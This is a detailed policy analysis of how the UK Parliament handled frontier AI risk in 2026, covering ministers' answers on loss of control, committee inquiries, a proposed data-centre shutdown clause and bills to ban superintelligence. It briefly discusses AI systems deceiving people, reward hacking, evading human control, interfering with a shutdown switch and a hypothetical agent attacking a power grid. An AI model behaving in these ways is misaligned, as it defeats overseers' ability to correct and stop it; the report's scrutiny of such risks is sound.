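On 20 February Mohamed tabled several written questions about planning for an AI emergency. One asked how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan's reply of 5 March, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contained no definition. He said that models might behave in unforeseen ways, that many experts took the possibility of loss of control seriously, and that a fund for research on keeping AI under control would distribute up to £27 million. He added that the government would legislate on the basis of evidence "where any serious gaps exist".

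Narayan gave exactly the same reply to four more of Mohamed's questions. Mohamed had asked whether the department had run exercises for such an event, how departments would coordinate, what the government was doing in the short and long term, and whether ministers should have legal powers to direct developers. Narayan used a second standard reply for seven others, including one about the emergency powers the government already held over AI companies. In that reply, Narayan promised vigilance but did not mention any powers.

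The Cabinet Office gave a slightly fuller answer. Its minister, Dan Jarvis, told Mohamed on 25 February that the science department kept an AI risk register that included loss-of-control scenarios, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Officials almost certainly needed some idea of what loss of control meant to write those scenarios. RAND had urged the government the previous July to agree on a definition. Narayan may have had one and decided not to publish it, or each department may have been using its own.

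In December 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote that unintended behaviour by AI models could, in a worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Narayan's written answer that month used nearly the same sentence, but omitted "catastrophic, irreversible" and attributed the belief to "many experts". By March he had also dropped the statement that the possibility "warrants close attention" from his standard reply.

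Peers mostly used stronger words than ministers. Fairfax and Foster spoke of extinction, and Neville-Jones of "a catastrophe for humanity". No minister used the word "extinction" in these exchanges. Peers also tended to describe superintelligence as something companies were trying to build, which a government could forbid, while ministers preferred to talk about "capabilities" and "emerging risks", which a government can monitor. The ministers' vocabulary is closer to what the institute can measure. Caution about a danger that nobody has observed is reasonable, but it does not explain why ministers gave the same answer to five different questions.

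### The economic case and the missing bill

Chris Holmes, a Conservative, opened a debate on 4 June about a cross-sector AI bill. The latest King's Speech had not included one, offering instead a "regulating for growth" bill that would let companies test new products under relaxed rules. Holmes was mainly worried about job applicants whom software rejects without their knowledge and artists whose work AI companies take without payment. Several other speakers brought the debate back to loss of control.

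Toby Young, a Conservative, made the economic case against regulation. He said AI was one of the few growing parts of the British economy, and that Britain might lose its third place in the world if it burdened the industry with rules. Start-ups, he argued, can't afford compliance departments as large companies can. He also said that Anthropic had voluntarily submitted Mythos to the AI Security Institute, which suggested that companies had commercial reasons to care about safety. He preferred common rules agreed with trading partners, beginning with the United States (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

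Mike Watson, a Labour peer who had signed the ControlAI statement, had drawn the opposite lesson from Mythos a few minutes earlier. He said Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public, but a company that cared more about profit might not have. Harding and others denied that regulation and growth were in conflict. In January Lord Colgrain, also a Conservative, had argued that the long wait for Labour's rules was itself bad for business, because companies had to prepare for measures they had not seen.

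Young's point about start-ups is a fair objection to a bill that covers every use of AI. It applies much less to Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", because those companies have plenty of lawyers.

Wendy Alexander, a Labour peer, told the House that the Trump administration had issued an order that week requiring companies to submit new frontier models for review. Lord Taylor of Warwick, who sits outside the parties, thought the American scheme was voluntary. Either way, the US government was doing more than Neville-Jones had expected in January. Alexander asked Lloyd whether Britain would now regulate AI at the point of development. Lloyd repeated that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and said she was expecting plans for safe AI innovation from 19 regulators.

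Mark Harper, a former Conservative cabinet minister, asked why the government had dropped its original commitment to legislate. Lloyd replied that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors. Both points were already true in 2024, when Labour made the commitment. Holmes asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. Lloyd said that consistency was not always the first priority and that the regulator in each market was well placed to decide.

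## British committees on frontier AI and national security

A minister can avoid an awkward question in the chamber by reading out a prepared paragraph, but this is harder in front of a committee, whose members can press the same point for an hour and call experts who disagree. Four parliamentary committees examined AI in 2026, and each mostly found the kind of danger that its remit covered.

### The national security committee

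The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has members from both Houses, including the chairs of the Commons defence and foreign affairs committees, the former National Security Adviser Mark Sedwill, and James Arbuthnot, who led the Lords inquiry into extreme risks in 2021. The committee began examining the government's new National Security Strategy in June 2025 and published its findings on 27 March 2026.

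The committee gave advanced AI little attention and wrote mainly about Russia, China, reliance on the United States, nuclear weapons, military reserves and the defence industry. It named rapid progress in AI as one of the changes that had unsettled British security, but did not give it a chapter. Only one of the 21 recommendations mentions AI by name, and none of the conclusions deals with superintelligence or loss of control.

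The committee's only recommendation that names AI is about China. The committee wanted ministers to publish a statement with each new treaty or economic agreement, explaining how they had taken account of national security, including "AI-enabled harms". Experts had warned that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could spread misinformation and exploit its users' data.

AI gets more attention in the chapter on sovereign capabilities, roughly the technologies a country can develop and control for itself. The committee largely treated AI as something Britain should have more of. Witnesses recommended autonomous weapons, better training and "adversarial AI", in which two autonomous agents teach each other new abilities. Someone worried about loss of control might have asked how people would supervise these agents. The committee concluded that Britain had a strong base of AI talent, that some sovereignty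 over AI would be desirable, and that the government must make use of this advantage.

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had heard about the control problem, though. At a hearing on 17 November, published as *Oral evidence* (2025), the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt said that sovereign capability in AI included being able to understand, test and govern systems, as well as develop or own them. He wanted Britain to be able to check whether a system could deceive people, and whether its reward function, the score it learns to maximise in training, could be hacked to produce very undesirable behaviour.

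Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, called this useful and then returned to the strategy's list of steel, munitions and batteries. The committee's report kept Shadbolt's definition but dropped deception and reward hacking.

Byrne sensibly went back to the list to find out whether it was clear enough for private companies to act on. But the exchange shows that, because the committee was checking a government strategy that treated AI as a capability to build, evidence about AI as a hazard had no obvious place in the report.

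The same hearing cast doubt on whether sovereignty requires a British rival to the largest American models. Shadbolt thought people too rarely questioned whether building very large models was the only way to compete. He pointed to Britain's work on alignment, including that of the AI Security Institute, as an existing strength. Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, complained that the government did not know enough about the global competition in technology, even from open sources.

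### A definition of sovereign AI

Ministers gave evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy on 26 January 2026. Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how much of the some £500 million the government had committed to the Sovereign AI Unit would go to national security. She also asked what "sovereignty" meant when people were worried that American interests dominated the unit (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

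Darren Jones, the Cabinet Office minister, gave no figure for national security. He said he didn't think the government had a written definition of sovereignty, but that he took it to mean having skills, capabilities and control over key infrastructure in the United Kingdom. Kidron then asked whether Britain was trying to own choke points, the parts of a supply chain that other countries can't easily do without. Jones replied that Britain could not do everything from making chips to selling consumer products, though it had great capabilities in parts of the chain.

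Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore who works for a defence start-up, suggested separating the technologies that need assured national control from those where relying on allies is acceptable or even useful. The committee took up the idea and recommended a written definition of sovereign capability with different levels, a list of the technologies the government wanted to develop, and an order of priority.

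The government refused to write the definition, saying it needed flexibility because technology and dependencies change. Its reply was dated 1 June, and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published it on 24 June. The government argued that a published list might go out of date and might reveal Britain's vulnerabilities to hostile states. It said businesses could instead look to the Industrial Strategy and to the 17 sensitive areas of the economy in which it screens foreign investment, and that a forthcoming defence investment plan would set out military priorities.

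It is reasonable to keep a detailed list secret, because an adversary would learn from it where to apply pressure. The case for keeping a definition secret is much weaker, since explaining what counts as partial sovereignty over AI doesn't reveal which parts Britain lacks. The government's list of 17 areas also suggests that it can publish some priorities safely.

Ministers did not say whether they would publish security statements with new agreements. They described their approach to China at some length but did not mention AI-enabled harms.

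Timing partly explains the report's thin treatment of frontier AI. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on 7 April, eleven days after the committee published its report. A nine-month inquiry can easily miss such a development. The government had less excuse in June, when it still presented AI chiefly as an industry to support and cited a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund as a way to strengthen national security.

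### The Treasury Committee's letters

The Treasury Committee used a quicker method. It wrote letters.

Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected large American firms, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) says most informed observers saw the decision as part marketing and part corporate responsibility.

On 15 April, ministers warned business leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI models could now find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They said this work had previously needed a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that the models could do it at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year earlier.

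In the Lords on 16 June, a peer complained that the AI Security Institute had found ways round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators, as Parallel Parliament records. The centre is the part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, that helps organisations defend their computers.

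Nine days later the Treasury Committee asked the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI models (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The centre answered on 16 July, and the committee published both letters on 2 September. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, had also written on 25 June to the Bank of England and to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms.

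The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, replied within two weeks. Bailey (2026) agreed that frontier AI posed cybersecurity risks and welcomed the committee's interest. He pointed to that week's Financial Stability Report and to the record of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system.

The Treasury Committee monitors the Treasury and the financial regulators, so it is chiefly concerned with frontier AI as a danger to banks, insurers and payments. The concern is that people could misuse AI to harm the financial system. Treating the system as a whole makes sense because banks often use the same software, so a flaw at one bank may exist at many others.

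A letter has less formal weight than a report, because the government doesn't have to answer a set of recommendations. But a committee can send a letter directly to the body that knows most about the subject. The security committee chose a full inquiry, and the government's reply alone took more than two months.

The cyber centre's head, Richard Horne, has described models like Mythos as "warning shots" and told organisations to improve their defences with "10 times urgency". But he told Sky News that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, saying the new models were only exposing more vulnerabilities, not finding new kinds of attack.

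Horne's distinction is technically fair, but it shouldn't reassure a bank much. A bank whose engineers can repair ten flaws a week is in serious trouble if attackers start finding a hundred, even if every flaw is of a familiar type. Kendall and Jarvis had stressed speed and scale for much the same reason. Horne and the ministers seem to disagree more about terminology than about the danger.

### When an American model is out of reach

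In July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported on Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Its evidence included an American restriction on an Anthropic model. Such a restriction can be a British security problem even if the model is safe, because British organisations may come to rely on a service that people in another country can withdraw.

Crawford argued to the security committee that a partner can gain a "strategic veto" if it can delay or deny parts, software updates or support just when Britain needs them. He was talking about weapons, where the buyer at least has the aircraft or missile, but a customer who uses a frontier model over the internet usually has no copy of it and can lose access immediately.

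The decision to hold back Mythos was Anthropic's own. A British minister can try to change a company's mind, and the AI Security Institute did get access to Mythos for testing. But if the US government limits who may use an American model, the company must comply regardless of what it has promised its British customers, and the minister has to negotiate with Washington instead.

China is usually seen as the rival, but the idea of rivalry also applies here, where an ally holds the leverage. In November, Denis Tunnicliffe, a Labour peer on the security committee, had said that Britain's competitor in technology was not the Russians but the Americans.

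The security committee had worried a good deal about Britain's dependence on the United States and recommended reducing it. Its list of examples included Trident missile maintenance, intelligence sharing, F-35 fighters, submarines and special forces, but not AI models. The committee discussed AI in another chapter, among the things Britain might build, whereas the science committee's subject combined AI and foreign dependence.

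Ministers have been reluctant to describe the American relationship as a risk. In January the Liberal Democrat MP Mike Martin repeatedly asked Jones whether Britain was "derisking" it, and Jones said he did not accept the premise. The June reply to the security committee went slightly further, calling for "interdependence and not overdependence" and saying the government was reducing its reliance on any single state.

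One restriction is good evidence that Britain can lose access to a model, but it doesn't show that the country should build its own. An organisation might protect itself more cheaply by making sure it can switch suppliers, or by keeping a less capable model that runs on its own machines. A weaker model may be fine for summarising documents, but not for finding software flaws before an attacker with a stronger one does.

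### The human rights committee

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights.

A committee with this remit has good reason to want a general law. The same person might encounter AI in a job application, a benefits claim and a police camera. They would have the same rights each time, but may have to complain to a different regulator about each, or find that no regulator is responsible. The committee was therefore asking ministers to give up their preference for leaving most AI to existing regulators.

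The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act, requires a state to protect life. That duty can support rules on AI that might help someone build a weapon or might escape human control. But the Convention also lets a state limit some rights, including privacy, for national security if the limits are lawful and necessary. A human rights committee therefore has to consider the dangers of the state's own AI as well as the dangers the state protects people from.

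The EU's AI Act exempts national security uses, so it does not cover some of the surveillance that human rights lawyers worry about most. Those drafting a comprehensive British bill would have to decide whether to include a similar exemption, and ministers would probably want one.

A single regulator could close gaps between sectors and gather scarce technical staff in one place, but it would still need a legal power to inspect frontier models before release. Without that power, it would depend on the companies' consent, as the AI Security Institute does.

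### What the committees could not see

The security committee complained repeatedly that the government withheld information from it. The National Security Council, where senior ministers discuss these matters, does not release its minutes. Jones told the committee that it was supposed to receive the council's agenda headings. The chair, Matt Western, replied that it had not yet received them, and Jones promised to look into it.

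The committee had also been unable to question the National Security Adviser in public, although its predecessors in every earlier parliament had done so. It called this "an indisputable barrier to effective scrutiny". The government had completed an audit of its policy on China in June 2025 but did not publish it, because disclosing most of the detail would damage British interests. Several witnesses wanted at least a public version, so that universities and technology firms would know how to deal with China.

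The most serious gap on AI was the lack of testimony from a minister in the science department, which runs the AI Security Institute. This had little to do with secrecy: the department declined to send a minister to the January hearing because, it argued, each department should answer for the science and technology in its own area. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, later agreed to appear, but she and the committee could not find a date before the report came out.

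Her absence was evident when ministers were asked about the science department's work. When Emily Thornberry asked about removing foreign disinformation from the internet, Jones apologised for not knowing much about how the department worked internally. When Kidron said the cyber security bill was surprisingly narrow, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, replied that the science department should account for its own bill. The committee wanted named ministers to be responsible for each commitment and appear when asked. The government supported ministerial accountability in principle, but wanted to decide which minister was best placed to speak.

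It also offered the committee confidential sessions where appropriate. These would help members judge whether ministers' claims were sound, but members can't use what they learn in confidence to show publicly why a policy is wrong.

The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, is the main exception to these limits. It was set up by law, has members from both Houses, and routinely sees classified material. The prime minister nominates its members before Parliament appoints them, and can require it to remove sensitive passages from its reports.

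The planned Chinese embassy in London shows the difference this access makes. On 20 January 2026 the Intelligence and Security Committee said that the national security concerns could be "satisfactorily mitigated", though it was not convinced that the government had worked out how China could be both an economic partner and a threat. Six days later a member of the strategy committee asked Jarvis what protective measures the government had taken, and he declined to discuss the technical details.

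The intelligence committee is well placed to examine classified evidence on how foreign states use frontier models for hacking, because the National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ. It is less clear whether the committee could examine the dangers of the models themselves. The AI Security Institute is part of the science department, not an intelligence agency, and much of the relevant evidence belongs to private companies, most of them American.

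## Proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems

In March 2026 the AI minister answered a question about the government's emergency powers over AI companies but did not name any such powers. That spring Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to create one by drafting a new clause, with ControlAI's help, for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from hackers. Ministers wanted the bill to pass, so his proposal did not have to compete with backbench bills for parliamentary time.

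Eleven MPs co-sponsored the clause: seven from Labour, two from the Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru, and the independent Iqbal Mohamed, who had asked many of the questions about emergency planning. One of the Conservatives, George Freeman, was a former science minister.

Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that the power would be a last resort. Data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on, count as critical national infrastructure, but he said there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). That claim may be slightly too strong, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, and they could perhaps use it to close a data centre. But the Act does not require data centres to prepare for such an order.

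### How the power would work

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow later regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers". The minister would not gain the power to shut down AI systems straight away, and much would depend on how the government wrote those regulations.

The minister could use the powers only in an "AI security or operational emergency". This requires reasonable grounds to believe that a network the bill protects has been compromised, that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The test applies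 whether the AI system acted by itself or on a person's instructions, so it covers both the control and misuse frames.

The minister could then order the shutdown of one AI system or a whole data centre, but only if the system causing the emergency is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services.

The clause is narrower than its supporters suggested. Sobel said it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and cases with enough evidence that something would go wrong. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also said it would help if someone was developing superintelligence on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But under the clause's wording, the compromise must already exist, and a model still in training is normally not available to the public.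 The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

The regulations would have to make data centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders and rehearse emergencies regularly. These duties would also apply to data centres that companies use to train AI. An operator that ignored these duties would commit an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or was about to, the regulations could allow the minister, or someone the minister appointed, to close the premises or turn off the systems directly.

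Operators would get written notice and reasons as soon as reasonably practicable after this kind of enforcement. Computer Weekly reported that the government would have to give operators as much notice of a shutdown as possible, but the clause does not require any advance warning. Operators could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation.

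These rights apply only to the enforcement powers. An operator that obeyed the original shutdown order would have no equivalent right under the clause, though it could presumably seek ordinary judicial review. The clause therefore gives the clearer remedy to an operator suspected of disobeying, which is odd.

Within seven days of a shutdown order, the minister would have to report to Parliament and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Before a data centre reopened, its operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The clause sets no maximum length for a shutdown.

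### A definition with the threat built in

The minister would also have to report every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies. Each report would cover superintelligent AI, which the clause describes as able to "autonomously compromise national security", evade human control and destabilise relations between states. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* treats this description as a definition of superintelligence, possibly the first in any law.

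The House of Lords Library defines superintelligence by ability alone, which leaves open whether it would be dangerous. Under ControlAI's definition, a system counts as superintelligent only if it could compromise national security.

That suits a campaign for official recognition of the threat, but a company could still argue that its system, however clever, remains under control and so is not superintelligent.

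The definition of superintelligence would have little legal effect because it appears only in the reporting duty. A minister could order a shutdown without showing that the system was superintelligent. This is sensible because a much less capable hacking agent could also cause a blackout.

### No vote in the Commons

MPs debated this and many other clauses on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Several speakers worried about kill switches, but mostly ones under foreign control. Matt Western, who chairs the national security committee, said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, cited the US government's decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

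The Commons held three votes on amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). None was on Sobel's clause, so the Commons never decided for or against a shutdown power. The votes were on a digital sovereignty strategy, which MPs rejected by 255 to 77, a register of hostile foreign powers, and sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. Sobel had also co-sponsored the amendment on information sharing, which lost by 246 to 162, as Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) shows.

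### Rejection and a different power in the Lords

The bill then went to the Lords, where no party has a majority. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI site Hugging Face, which gave the sponsors a real incident to cite. Writing in PoliticsHome, Sobel urged peers to take his clause forward. In early September, Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, proposed a similar clause. He called it a "vital safety net" and a "democratically accountable" way to stop a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

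By 11 September the government had rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office, which now leads on AI safety, told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the statement. The statement is true but only partly answers the proposal, because Sobel's clause was meant for an emergency in which a system in a British data centre was already doing serious harm. Turning off that system could help even if others existed abroad.

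Mondaq (2026) noted that government opposition makes the amendment much less likely to become law but does not stop it from progressing. Peers do not appear to have voted on it. In early September the bill was in Grand Committee, where peers can accept an amendment only if nobody objects. The bill was still before Parliament in November.

Ministers were also seeking to widen their own powers. Baroness Lloyd's amendments, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let a minister order a provider of essential services to stop using or disable a supplier's product because of a risk to national security, even if the supplier is in another country. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, and would normally have to consult the provider and the supplier first.

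With this power, a minister could make a British electricity company drop a dangerous American AI service, even if the service ran entirely in the United States. Sobel's clause could not apply to such a service. But the supplier power covers only products that an organisation uses, so it could not stop hackers from using an AI service to attack that organisation.

Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had also been exploring narrower measures on national security. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations and a consultation with industry would come later.

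### An attack on a power network

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent to thousands of British businesses. Some copies run in a data centre near London, and others in Ireland and Virginia. The copies begin breaking into the computers that control part of Britain's electricity network, and several towns lose power.

This seems to meet the emergency test, but the minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system is involved and has to know where it is running. Establishing both may take time. After November's attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the prime minister could only infer that the attackers had used AI.

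The minister orders staff at the London data centre to turn off the agent. If they can't separate it from other customers' programs, they shut down the whole data centre. This stops the copies of the agent running in London. A blackout would not have stopped them, because data centres have backup generators.

The copies in Ireland and Virginia keep running and can attack the same British computers over the internet. The order also does nothing about passwords the agent has stolen or malicious software it has already planted, and the towns remain without power until engineers restore the supply. The minister has to ask the American company, or the Irish and US governments, to stop the other copies. Meanwhile, the electricity company can disconnect its control computers from outside networks.

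The shutdown would give the engineers valuable time if the London copies were doing most of the work, but very little if the agent could move its work abroad within seconds.

### Limited reach

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the BBC that switching off access to a model would do little to protect Britain from superintelligence built in the United States. His objection is convincing for superintelligence but weaker for an ordinary cyberattack, where stopping some of the machines may be worthwhile. Mondaq argued that a kill switch can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it.

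The sponsors partly agree. Sobel wrote that the power was "not without its limits" and that Parliament also had to deal with superintelligence itself, which he proposed to ban in a separate bill. Miotti argued that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut down a threat within its own borders.

Others think that sovereignty requires more than the power to shut AI down. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that industry figures welcomed the proposal but wanted British firms to rely less on foreign technology. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend running frontier AI in Britain to guard against a "foreign kill switch", after an American licensing order in June 2026 showed that access could disappear. If British organisations followed this advice, a minister could shut down more of the AI they use, but doing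 so would also disrupt more of their work.

### Damage to other services

Westminster Brief's report of the Lords debate in July notes that a data centre may hold hospital records and run financial systems. Turning it off could cause the same large-scale disruption to essential services that the power is supposed to prevent. The trade publication A-Team Insight warns that without good records of which services depend on which systems, the authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling much else.

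The clause would partly deal with this by allowing the minister to order the shutdown of a single AI system, and the required equipment and rehearsals should make that easier. However, many data centre operators rent space to other companies and don't know exactly which programs are running there. The clause also does not expressly require the minister to compare the harm from a shutdown with the harm from the attack.

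The emergency channel could also become a target. A hostile state that gained control of it might be able to turn off British data centres. The clause would require the channel to be secure, but no communication system is perfectly secure.

### One minister's decision

A single minister could order a shutdown without first getting permission from a court or Parliament, or consulting the AI Security Institute. An attack may move too fast to wait for any of these. The sponsors can point to safeguards such as the high threshold for an order and the report to Parliament within seven days. But Parliament's debates would not have to end in a vote, and a mistaken order could stay in force for a long time.

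The government's amendments contain a stronger safeguard. Urgent regulations that ministers make under the supplier power lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. Sobel's clause could have set a similar time limit on shutdown orders without slowing the first response.

In the same list of amendments, Clement-Jones proposed removing some of ministers' powers to rewrite the Act by regulation and letting firms appeal to a tribunal against penalties for disobeying national security directions. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* found that the government's 64 amendments gave more power to the executive than to those who scrutinise it. Ministers can therefore reject a kill switch without choosing a weaker executive.

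### The Australian and American bills

Andrew Gee, an independent member of the Australian House of Representatives, introduced his AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill on 7 September 2026. It would require certain advanced AI systems to have mechanisms that let people restrict them, suspend them or shut them down, according to the Cowra Guardian (2026). The government could intervene in "serious circumstances". That phrase sounds looser than Sobel's three-part test, but the newspaper did not report the bill's exact trigger, which official would decide, or any right of appeal.

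Gee's requirement would apply to AI systems, whereas Sobel would put most of the duties on data centres. A switch built into the system could be more precise, since using it need not affect the data centre's other customers. But a system that had escaped its operators' control might interfere with a built-in switch more easily than with the data centre's power supply.

His bill would also ban the construction and major expansion of AI data centres until Parliament had set up safeguards and expressly ended the ban. Existing centres could stay open. Michael McCormack, the member for Riverina, talked about water, electricity and the three centres that companies wanted to build in his home town. Dai Le, the independent who seconded Gee's motion, was concerned about household bills and jobs. Support for the bill is therefore weak evidence that members fear losing control of AI. The House had not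 scheduled any further debate when the Cowra Guardian reported on the bill.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act was still at a very early stage in September, according to TechRadar, which did not describe what would trigger a shutdown, who would order it or what safeguards would apply. Sobel described the American proposals as powers to shut down dangerous AI "proactively", which suggests that officials might not have to wait for an attack. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so a power like this would matter more there than in Britain or Australia. Officials could use it to shut down the copies in Virginia, and perhaps models that companies have not yet released.

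## The British and American bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington proposed to make it a crime to build superintelligence, whereas a shutdown power is for stopping a dangerous AI system that already exists. Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the Commons on 8 September. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House of Representatives the next day.

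Neither bill is likely to become law soon, but both are worth reading closely because legislation, unlike a campaigner's call for a ban, has to define superintelligence and specify who could go to prison and how violations would be detected.

### What the British bill would ban

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gave him a prominent slot. UK Parliament (2026) listed his motion between a ministerial statement on online safety and a motion on the health bill. ControlAI had drafted the bill for him. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from the text that Parliament printed, has 42 sections. It gives the new powers to the home secretary, who is responsible for the police and MI5, rather than to the technology secretary.

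Under section 3, a system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the work of the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

The definition does not mention intelligence or compare the system with people. It also does not require the system to act by itself, so a tool that does such damage only on a criminal's orders would qualify. A few months earlier, in the spring, Sobel and the same campaign group had proposed a shutdown clause with a narrower definition, which covered only AI that could compromise national security autonomously.

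The draft would make it an offence to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system. Much of it deals with "precursors", because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late if the sponsors are right about the danger.

Precursor resources are measurable inputs that developers need. The home secretary would have to list computing power from specialised AI chips, and could add other resources. Companies that supply a large share of that computing power would keep a register of their customers, recording how much each customer used and, as far as the company knew, why. Any supplier that suspected a crime under the Act would have to report it, much as a bank must report suspected money laundering.

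Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. Four would be on the list from the beginning:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money or credit
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

Each skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding the use of these skills in training. The home secretary would have to explain to Parliament the reasoning behind the precautions and review that reasoning at least every six months.

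Precursor accelerants are scientific goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names one, automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train or test other AI systems without a person approving each important stage. Deliberately working towards this would be a crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence.

The home secretary could also issue an emergency direction when a precursor skill was reaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The developer would have to stop or change the activity even if it had broken no law. This power would cover a model still in training, which Sobel's shutdown clause would not have done. A direction could last six months, and the home secretary could renew it by reviewing it and giving Parliament the reasons. The draft does not provide for a vote in Parliament or an appeal to a court.

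### A firm that trains a hacking model

Suppose a firm with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion uses a British data centre to train a model to break into computer networks unaided. It plans to sell the model to banks so they can find weaknesses in their own networks before criminals do.

Section 5 covers this skill because the model can gain unauthorised access independently. A system still counts as independent if people only approve its work as a formality or supply it with access and resources. The model would therefore still count as independent if a bank employee gave it the address of a network and started it.

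Section 7 makes the training an offence, because any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. The prosecution would have to show that the firm deliberately set out to train a better hacker, but not that the firm wanted superintelligence, that the model came anywhere near it, or that the training worked. Neither the benefit to the banks nor a voluntary safety code is a defence.

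Section 8 matters if the hacking ability was an accident, for example if the firm only wanted a model that could repair software, but the model also turned out to be good at breaking into it. The prosecution would then have to prove recklessness. The draft presumes a substantial risk, because the training improved a precursor skill. The prosecution must still show that the firm ignored the risk, or carried on when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. Skipping a relevant precaution required by law would be enough to establish recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary. A firm that took every precaution and stopped at the first warning would have a good chance of acquittal.

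Section 17 sets the maximum fine at £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same limits as in the Online Safety Act of 2023. For this firm the maximum is £2 billion. If the offence continued, the court could impose a further fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about £2.7 million, for each day. The court would also have to confiscate the model and order its destruction, unless investigators needed it as evidence.

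The firm's executives could go to prison for life. Engineers who took part could too, unless they showed that they had no such intention, could not reasonably have known what they were doing and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. In sentencing, the court would consider how senior each person was and whether they had tried to reduce the risk.

Section 38 of the British draft bill limits the ban to activities that take place in substantial part in the United Kingdom, so a firm that developed superintelligence entirely in Virginia would commit no offence. A firm that designed the model in London and trained it in America might still commit an offence, because the draft counts technical and organisational steps as well as computing.

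### The letter to Burnham and the government's refusal

The government decided not to support the bill before most MPs had heard of it. Figueiredo reported this decision on the day Sobel presented the bill. The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers was dated three days later, so it was an attempt to change a decision ministers had already made.

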